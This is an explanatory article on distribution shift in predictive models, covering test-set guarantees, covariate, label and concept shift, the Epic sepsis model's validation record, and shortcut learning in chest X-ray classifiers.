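# Distribution shift after deployment: changed data, feedback effects and adversaries

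## What a test score promises about deployment

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build and test a predictive model and the data it receives in use. Banks, hospitals, mail providers and search engines choose among such models largely by their scores on past cases with known outcomes. A model can fail in use even if its test score was accurate. Conditions may have changed since the data was collected, or decisions based on the model's predictions may alter the outcomes it predicts. Where money or attention depends on a prediction, somebody usually also has a reason to manipulate the model's inputs.

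### Expected loss and the test set

Most predictive models come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that pair a case with its correct answer. The recorded facts about a case are its features, x, and the answer is its label, y. A model is a function f that turns features into a prediction, f(x). Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 past loans and wants a model that returns a probability of default. The features are each applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and number of late payments. The label is whether the borrower defaulted within three years.

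A loss function, ℓ, puts a number on how bad a prediction is. The simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that its average is the error rate. What the lender would like to keep low is the expected loss, the average over all the cases that could arrive, with likely cases counting for more. If P is the probability distribution of features and labels together, then

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows P.

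Expected loss depends on both the model and the distribution of cases over which it is measured. The same model may have quite different expected losses on the training distribution (the source of its training examples) and the deployment distribution (the source of the cases it is used on).

Nobody can calculate R exactly, because nobody knows P. The lender has only a finite file, and the average loss on the loans used for training is a poor guide to R, because a program that memorised those loans would score perfectly without being able to predict anything about the next applicant. So the lender shuffles the file, trains on 40,000 loans, and uses the average loss on the other 10,000 as the test score. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is to allow any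 method on the training set and then rank the resulting models by their scores on the test set.

This works because the 10,000 loans come from the same distribution as the rest and played no part in the choice of f, so their average loss is an unbiased estimate of R(f, P). *Generalization in Classification*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works out how precise the estimate is. For an error rate, its standard deviation is at most √(0.25/n) with n test cases, so doubling the precision takes four times as many cases. About 2,500 cases bring the standard deviation down to 0.01. With 10,000, two standard deviations come to 0.01, so the estimate is within 0.01 of the true error rate with roughly 95% confidence. This relies on a large-sample approximation; a bound that also holds for finite samples requires about 15,000 cases.

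This assurance covers only one model, which the analyst fixed before looking at the test set. An analyst who tries twenty models on the same 10,000 loans can no longer rule out that one of them got a flattering score by luck. Using each model's score to design the next is worse, because information about the test set then leaks into the design. Both problems make the score a less reliable estimate of R(f, P). A fresh test set from the same source fixes them, but it doesn't address distribution shift.

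### What the common measures count

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, though some may do much more harm than others, so people who evaluate models usually report several other measures too. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's test loans include 100 defaults, and the lender flags every applicant whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold. This rule flags 150 applicants, 80 of whom defaulted.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 80 of 150, or 53%. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags, here 70 of 900, or about 8%. A lower threshold catches more defaulters but turns away more people who would have repaid.

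Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 applicants with a predicted default risk of 20% do default. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold, because the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

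Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can hide badly wrong probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. They add that no AUC is high enough to make a model "useful", since usefulness depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Surgeons who use ADNEX with a 10% threshold accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, which is a medical judgement that no test set contains.

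### The distribution behind the score

All of these measures are averages over a distribution, and a random split estimates them for the distribution the file came from. To apply those estimates to deployment, the lender has to assume that future applicants come from the same distribution. The usual form of this assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, we can't conclude anything about performance on new cases without this assumption or another in its place.

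A test score alone cannot guarantee how a classifier will perform once conditions change. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of classifying cats and dogs when the pictures stay the same but every label flips. A classifier that was always right is now always wrong, and nobody who sees only the pictures can tell that anything has changed. Real changes are rarely this extreme, but ruling out the harmful ones requires knowledge of the world that the test data cannot provide.

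The same textbook section describes a more realistic case, in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used samples from university students as the healthy group. The company was told that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but that this meant very little because the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. Randomly splitting the samples into training and test sets would have confirmed the near-perfect score, because both sets would have contained the same differences.

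*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, meaning text written to make a language model misbehave. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out examples from the same datasets that supplied its training data. Cross-validation, which repeats the split so that each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, gave 0.996. When the researchers left a whole dataset out of training and tested on that, AUC fell to 0.912. This means that, given one harmless and one malicious prompt, the classifier ranked the harmless one as more suspicious about 3 times in 1,000 on familiar sources and 88 times in 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. Both AUCs are accurate for the distributions they were measured on, but the lower AUC is probably closer to what a company would see, since its users write prompts that no dataset collected.

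Medical statisticians routinely make this distinction. Van Calster and colleagues separate internal validation, which uses data from the same population as the training data, from external validation, which uses data from people in another place, period or setting. A model can perform well on external validation, even though it is the harder test. ADNEX, which was developed on data from 5,909 patients recruited up to 2012, still had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

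Evaluators can also make the test harder in stages. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) does this for a system intended for mines. It tests first on a random split, then on a person and a device that were both absent from training. It then re-tests the unchanged models on recordings that the same person made years later, with a generation of device that did not exist at training time. It also measures how often the models predict a class that is no longer present at the site, an error that a score computed only on the present classes would hide.

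Even the strictest of these tests uses previously recorded data. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that writing down a probability distribution does not make future cases follow it. Anyone who claims a level of performance has to argue that the tested population resembles the intended one. How strong that argument can be depends on why the data might change.

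### Three sources of change

The world may change independently of the lender's actions. If interest rates rise or a large employer closes, borrowers with a given income and debt default more often than the lender's records suggest. Testing on last year's loans helps here by giving at least some idea of how quickly old patterns become outdated.

Using the model may change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the lender charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk, and the larger monthly payments push some of them into default who would have repaid at the ordinary rate. The prediction has then helped cause those defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this influence of predictions on their own targets performativity, and observe that in machine learning it often surfaces as distribution shift. No loan in the original file had an interest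 rate set by this model, so the effect is missing from the test data however the lender splits the file.

People may also change the data to defeat the model. For example, loan brokers might send in trial applications, notice that three years in a job tends to win approval, and coach their clients to write "three years". The clients are no more likely to repay than before, so job tenure stops distinguishing good risks from bad. Dive into Deep Learning gives a similar example in which a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default, and soon all applicants wear Oxfords.

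These categories overlap. The brokers are reacting to the model's deployment, so their manipulation could also count as an effect of its use. Manipulation is a separate category here because an adversary, unlike a recession, searches for the model's weak points and searches again after the lender has fixed them.

### Lipton's argument about explanations

These three problems appear together in a short workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which mainly asks why people want machine-learning models to be interpretable and what they mean by the word. Lipton found that researchers gave varied and sometimes conflicting reasons and seldom defined the term. He inferred that anyone who asks for an explanation must care about something the usual measures miss, since those measures need only predictions and true labels. The 2018 version in *Communications of the ACM*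 attributes the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between test-set performance and the real consequences of deployment.

Transferability is one of the motives on Lipton's list. He wrote that developers judge generalisation on a random partition of data from a single distribution, whereas people carry their skills into unfamiliar situations, and that developers already deploy models where that ability is necessary. He then discussed environments that change over time, models whose use alters the environment (his example was a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk) and adversaries. For adversaries, he cited images altered too slightly for a person to notice, which neural networks misclassified; later versions added credit scores that borrowers can manipulate. He pointed out that the image errors are not evidence of overfitting in the classical sense, because the networks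 generalise well to ordinary test data. In the other cases too, the test score may be correct for data like the test set without measuring how the model will perform in deployment.

This is a persuasive account of why people ask for explanations, but it does not establish that explanations supply what the test score lacks. They might, as a hypothetical example from the 2018 text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests. An image classifier's training data contain no orange objects except basketballs, so it learns to call anything orange a basketball and does well on held-out images. A person told that the model relies on colour would spot the problem at once, without new data. But this depends on the person already knowing that other orange things exist, and on the explanation being right about the model.

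Lipton had doubts about the second point. He divided the field into transparent models, whose rules or terms a person can read directly, and post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Readable terms can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Among post hoc methods he singled out the saliency map, a picture of which pixels most affect a prediction, because changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. By 2018 he was also complaining that the field had no rigorous standard for a correct explanation. He asked researchers to set a clear objective for each post hoc method and show evidence that the method achieves it.

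Suitable evidence on transferability would come from giving people explanations of several models, some of which will fail in deployment, and checking whether they pick out the failures more often than people who see only test scores. Lipton reported no such experiment and left the question open. The closest he came was a passing remark in the 2016 text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models seem to have a better record than deep networks at identifying weaknesses in training data, though he knew of no theoretical reason for it. The 2018 text still credits linear models with a better record in studying the natural world but omits the remark about training data.

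## Three ways the data can change, and what each does to errors

Recessions, a model's own decisions and adversaries can all cause distribution shift. The part of the distribution that changes mostly determines how much harm the shift does and whether anyone can correct for it without collecting new outcomes.

Let p stand for probabilities in the training distribution and q for probabilities in the deployment distribution. The probability of meeting a case with features x and label y splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

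p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features, p(x), while the probability of the label given the features, p(y | x), stays the same. A lender might get more self-employed applicants, each as likely to default as a similar applicant was before. Label shift is a change in the distribution of the labels, p(y), while the probability of the features given the label, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, a disease might become more common while its symptoms do not change. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same loan application now carries a different risk of default.

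These definitions overlap. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is usually weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Label shift therefore changes p(y | x) too. It has its own name because anyone who knows the new class frequencies can calculate the change using Bayes' rule. The term concept shift is best kept for changes that can't be calculated this way. However, *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) notes that some writers treat "concept drift" and "domain shift" as the same thing while others separate them.

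It is impossible to tell from unlabelled data alone which assumption is right, but knowing what causes what helps. Covariate shift is a natural assumption when the features help cause the label, as debts help cause default. Label shift is a natural assumption in diagnosis, because the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the features). Lipton and colleagues credit this rule of thumb to earlier work by Schölkopf and others.

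### Covariate shift and importance weights

Suppose 90% of the lender's past applicants were salaried and 10% were self-employed. Its model is wrong about 5% of the salaried applicants and 30% of the self-employed, whose incomes are harder to judge from a form. The test error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. The lender then starts advertising to small traders, and the mix becomes 30% salaried and 70% self-employed. Nothing has changed within either group, but the overall error is now 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%.

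The lender could have worked this out from its old test data. Under covariate shift q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x), and multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns the expected loss in deployment into a weighted average over the training distribution:

R(f, Q) = E[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows P and w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

Statisticians call w(x) an importance weight. Here it is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for a salaried applicant and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for a self-employed one. A test set of 1,000 loans would contain about 45 errors on salaried applicants and 30 on the self-employed. The weighted count is 45 × 1/3 + 30 × 7 = 225, or 22.5% of the test set. With dozens of features, the lender can't calculate the weights from a simple table, but it can train a second classifier to tell old applications from new ones and convert that classifier's probabilities into weights.

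Shimodaira proposed in 2000 that the same weights be used in training, so that cases more common after deployment count for more. This may help if the original model fit the large group at the expense of the small one. But if self-employed applicants are simply harder to predict, the error will stay near 22.5% whatever the weights.

Weighting also makes the data less informative, because a few heavily weighted loans dominate the average. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². The weights of the 1,000 loans sum to 900 × 1/3 + 100 × 7 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49 = 5,000. The effective sample size is therefore about 1,000²/5,000 = 200, which makes the margin of error more than twice as wide as it would be with 1,000 equally weighted loans. If only one of the 1,000 loans had gone to a self-employed applicant, its weight would be 700 and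 the effective sample size about 2.

If the training data contains no self-employed applicants, p(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. An analyst who reweighted the file anyway would still get an error of 5%, since it contains only salaried applicants. The true error could lie anywhere from 1.5% to 71.5%, depending on how often the model is wrong about self-employed applicants. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is also ill-defined here, because nobody can say whether p(y | x) has changed for an x that never occurred before. The paper proposes a replacement measure that analysts can estimate from finite samples, but a lender that wants to know how self-employed people repay still has to lend to some and record what happens.

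### Label shift and prior correction

Suppose a diagnostic model has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. A specialist hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease. It flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 40 of the 800 who are not, so precision is 180/220, or 82%. General practitioners then start using the model on their own patients, only 2% of whom have the disease. Out of 1,000 of these patients, it flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 49 of the 980 who are not, so precision falls to 18/67, or 27%.

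Recall, the false-positive rate and AUC don't reveal this problem, because they depend only on p(x | y), which hasn't changed. The overall error rate even falls slightly, from 6.0% to 5.1%. But a doctor who was right about four in five flagged patients is now right about just over one in four.

The model's probabilities are too high as well, but a short calculation corrects them. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability of a positive divided by the probability of a negative. Under label shift the evidence in the features keeps its strength and only the starting odds change:

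new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds).

A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The class odds were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and are now 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.0204/0.25 ≈ 0.327, a probability of about 0.25. A clinic that treats patients above a 50% risk would now treat only those with an original score above about 0.92. This prior correction requires the original scores to be calibrated, and it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

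Developers often create label shift themselves by training on balanced classes. Raschka describes a spam filter trained on half spam and half legitimate mail, then used where only 10% of messages are spam. In that case the developer may know the new rate from other records. Otherwise, the method of Lipton and colleagues estimates it from the model's predictions. If π is the new share of positives, the model should flag a share 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) of cases. The general practitioners see 6.7% flagged, which gives π = (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2%. With more than two classes, the method solves a system of linear equations built from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class.

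The estimate will still work if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its predictions distinguish the classes to some extent and the training data include every class. But the method depends heavily on p(x | y) staying the same. Suppose the disease still affects 2% of patients, but a harmless virus with similar symptoms doubles the false-positive rate to 0.10. The model would then flag 11.6% of patients, and the formula would estimate that 7.8% have the disease, almost four times the true rate.

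### Concept shift and the need for new labels

Suppose 5% of restaurant owners with a particular financial record defaulted in the old file. Rents then rise, and 20% of owners with the same record default. The mix of applications hasn't changed, so q(x) = p(x) and every covariate weight is 1. Reweighting therefore leaves the old file unchanged, and the estimated risk stays at 5%.

Applying the full weight, q(x, y)/p(x, y), would correct the old data by counting each default four times and each repayment 0.84 times. But the four is the new default rate, 20%, divided by the old rate, 5%, so the lender would already need to know the rate it wants to estimate. More applications don't help either, because the forms look the same whatever the risk. Only new outcomes reveal the change, and when the label is default within three years, a complete set takes three years to arrive.

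Sometimes the lender can find a missing feature instead. Suppose that, among applicants with a given record, 10% are on temporary contracts and default at a rate of 25%, while the other 90% default at a rate of 5%. If the temporary share rises to 50%, the combined default rate rises from 7% to 15%. A lender that does not record contract type sees this as a concept shift, while one that does sees a covariate shift, which it can correct with weights. So whether a change counts as concept shift depends partly on what the data include.

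### Which kind dominates in real data

Much research on robust models concentrates on covariate shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether that emphasis suits tabular data, data in rows and columns like the lender's file, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census records, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They trained models on data from one place or period, tested them on data from another, and divided each loss of accuracy between covariate shift and concept shift.

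*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method for dividing the change in a model's loss into a covariate-shift part and a concept-shift part. The analyst first constructs a shared distribution of inputs that are common in both the training and deployment data, then measures how the loss changes over three steps: moving from the training inputs to the shared inputs, replacing the training labels there with deployment labels, and moving from the shared inputs to the deployment inputs. The second step gives the concept-shift part, because the inputs stay the same. The first and third steps give the covariate-shift part.

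Liu and colleagues report 169 pairs of datasets in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They attribute the loss mainly to concept shift in 80% of the pairs according to their introduction, and in 87.2% according to their detailed results. They also give figures for seven examples, and they constructed the last one by changing the mix of ages within California.

| Prediction task and change | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
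|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

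Almost all the natural shifts in WhyShift are between places. In the one comparison over time, covariate shift dominated, and data from a lender that stays in one country might shift in a similar way. The method has no separate category for label shift, so some of what it attributes to concept shift may be a change in class frequencies that prior correction could handle.

The suspected cause is missing features. Census tables leave out many local conditions that affect income, whereas a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it. Liu and colleagues therefore expect strong concept shift to be rarer in image data. Namkoong's case study in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* supports this explanation. A model trained in California to predict income did better in Puerto Rico once its features included language.

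Concept shift also makes test scores less useful for choosing between models. Across the model configurations in WhyShift, accuracy on the original data explained 84% of the variation in accuracy after the constructed age shift, which is a covariate shift. Choosing the model with the best test score was fairly safe in that case. Original accuracy explained 19% of the variation for income in Puerto Rico and only 4% for accidents in Oregon, where choosing by test score was close to arbitrary.

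*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), the group's expanded study, reached the same conclusion about prevalence. It covered 172 pairs and 45 methods, including distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case within a chosen range of distributions. These robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the choice of range.

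The difference persists in newer models. TabPFN v2 is a neural network pre-trained on many tables so that it can make predictions on new ones. On nine datasets, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that both it and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both, but by a smaller margin under covariate shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine pre-trained models, including later versions of TabPFN, and found that they show the same relationship between ordinary and shifted performance as older methods.

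### The Epic sepsis model

In medicine, several kinds of shift occur together more often than not, according to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026). The Epic sepsis model is a well-documented case. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by an abnormal response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released the model in 2018 to warn clinicians of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

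Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

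The gap can't all be attributed to new patients, because the two evaluations also defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and left out alerts that came after clinicians had acted. The same patient record could therefore have a different correct answer in each evaluation, which is a change in p(y | x) caused by how people defined the label.

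Timing alone made a large difference to the model's measured performance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 patients, in which the model had an AUC of 0.87 using predictions from the entire hospital stay. The AUC was 0.62 using only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model relied on signs that clinicians were already worried. Such signs would be a shortcut feature, because they predict the recorded label but are absent when a warning would be most useful.

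The patients did change in 2020, and Michigan switched the model off that April because COVID-19 was causing so many false alerts. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) explains that fever relates to sepsis differently in people with the coronavirus than in most of the training patients. This resembles the temporary-contract example, with infection status as the missing feature.

Changes in record-keeping can cause similar trouble. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, could not obtain Epic's model, so they built their own from its published list of features, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. A neural network trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUC of 0.729 on other patients from those years and 0.525 on patients from 2017–2019. Randomly splitting the data from all years into training and test sets gave an AUC of 0.787, which hid the decline.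 Much of the decline came from the hospital's switch in 2015 to a new system of diagnosis codes, which were absent from the training data. Without any diagnosis codes, the AUC on the 2017–2019 patients rose to 0.671, while the random-split AUC fell only slightly, to 0.783.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version. Counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the range slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the health systems, so a threshold copied from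 one hospital to another could perform very differently.

At those thresholds, precision was only 13% to 26%, partly because sepsis is rare. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, but its precision was 20%, and sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters analysed. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but its precision was 26%, and sepsis occurred in 6.4% of encounters. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon and everything else had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

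The second version's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared one set of its predictions with three standard definitions. Depending on the definition, sepsis occurred in 1.2% to 2.9% of the same 198,494 encounters, and AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

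## Why models learn features that fail elsewhere

Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on features that predict well in its training data but fail elsewhere. The Epic sepsis model, for example, may have used signs that clinicians were already worried about a patient. Nothing in ordinary training discourages shortcut learning, and testing on a random split of the same data usually doesn't reveal it.

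### How training favours a shortcut

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect a lung disease from 10,000 X-rays, half of them from patients who have the disease. The hospital sends most of its sick patients to one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Predicting disease whenever the mark appears is correct for 95% of the images. Predicting it from a medical sign, such as a cloudy patch on the lung, is correct for 85%. At other hospitals, predictions based on the sign are still correct 85% of the time, but predictions based on the mark are correct only 50% of the time.

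Training searches for the function f with the lowest average loss on the 10,000 images. That average depends only on how well predictions match labels, not on whether a feature has any medical connection to the disease. Suppose the mark and the sign make their errors independently. The mark is wrong on 500 images. The sign is right on 425 of those, but it is wrong on 1,425 of the 9,500 images where the mark is right. A classifier that used the sign instead of the mark would therefore make 1,000 more errors.

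The random test split has the same flaw, because its images come from the same scanners as the training images. A model that relies on the mark scores 95% on this split, and one that relies on the sign scores 85%, so a hospital that picks the higher score gets the model that fails elsewhere. Collecting more images from the same hospital would only make the 10-point difference more certain.

A flexible model would use both features but would still follow the mark when they disagree. The mark multiplies the odds of disease by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the sign multiplies them by 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7. If both point to disease, the odds are about 108, a probability of 99%. If the mark points to disease and the sign does not, the odds are 19/5.7 ≈ 3.4, a probability of 77%. The model's yes-or-no answers are therefore identical to the mark's and are right half the time at other hospitals. When the two features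 agree there, the model gives its answer a probability of 99% but is right only 85% of the time.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a neural network that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they considered cancerous. They may have used information that the photographs lack, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. But a model meant to help doctors reach a diagnosis has to work on lesions that no one has marked yet.

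### Two studies of chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and they kept the Indiana images for external testing. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

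Much of that 0.931 AUC required no medical information. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this ranking can't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which differed between the hospitals. Even without the token, most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

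Hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also deliberately varied the strength of the shortcut. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
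| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The balanced set produced the worst internal score and the best external one. The Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The internal scores are much stronger evidence that the networks exploited the hospital's identity when it improved their predictions. However, performance did not always drop at a new site. Networks trained on only one hospital's data did about as well in Indiana as on their own hospital's patients.

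A model can learn shortcuts even if it is used in only one hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia rates were 33% in the emergency department and 41% on the wards, so a model could use the scanner type to help predict pneumonia. Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that detected tubes could pass every external test and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

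In a more extreme case, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical one of these detectors. Its positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images from 112,120 NIH X-rays. When they tested it on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. Performance also fell sharply when they trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

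The researchers checked two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's complexity probably wasn't the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some X-rays labeled positive might have shown no visible disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues found more direct evidence by editing the images. Saliency maps had highlighted the markers for left and right, so the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The test shows that a medically meaningless marker could outweigh everything else in an X-ray,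 but one pair of images can't show how large the effect usually is.

Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so this difference could explain some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of disease. That seems likely, though they did not measure how much of the half that remained on that data depended on shortcuts.

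*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic. How the data was collected seems to matter a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Data can be inconsistent even within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on its original patients and 0.67 on a second group from the same institution.

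### Underspecification

In the scanner example, the wrong model has the better test score. Sometimes the right and wrong models have the same score. Suppose the mark and the sign had agreed on every image the hospital collected. Let s be +1 if the sign is present and −1 if it is absent, let m record the mark in the same way, and let the classifier predict disease when

a·s + b·m > 0.

Because s = m throughout the data, a·s + b·m always equals (a + b)·s. The weights a = 1, b = 0 and the weights a = 0, b = 1 therefore give identical predictions, training losses and test scores on this data. At a hospital where the mark m is random, the classifier that uses only s is as accurate as before, and the one that uses only m is right half the time. Distinguishing the classifiers requires images with one feature but not the other, and the original data has none.

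D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar loss on held-out data. Which one it returns can depend on choices that nobody considers important, such as the random seed, a number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. In practice, researchers tend to publish directions for building a model rather than the model itself, and the same directions can yield a range of models, as DeGrave said in an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

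D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training copies of a model that differed only in such incidental choices and checking that their ordinary test scores matched. They then gave the copies stress tests, which measure behaviour that a random split does not. One kind compares performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Another uses data from a new source or deliberately degraded images. A third changes one detail of an input and checks whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't, much as DeGrave's team did with the markers.

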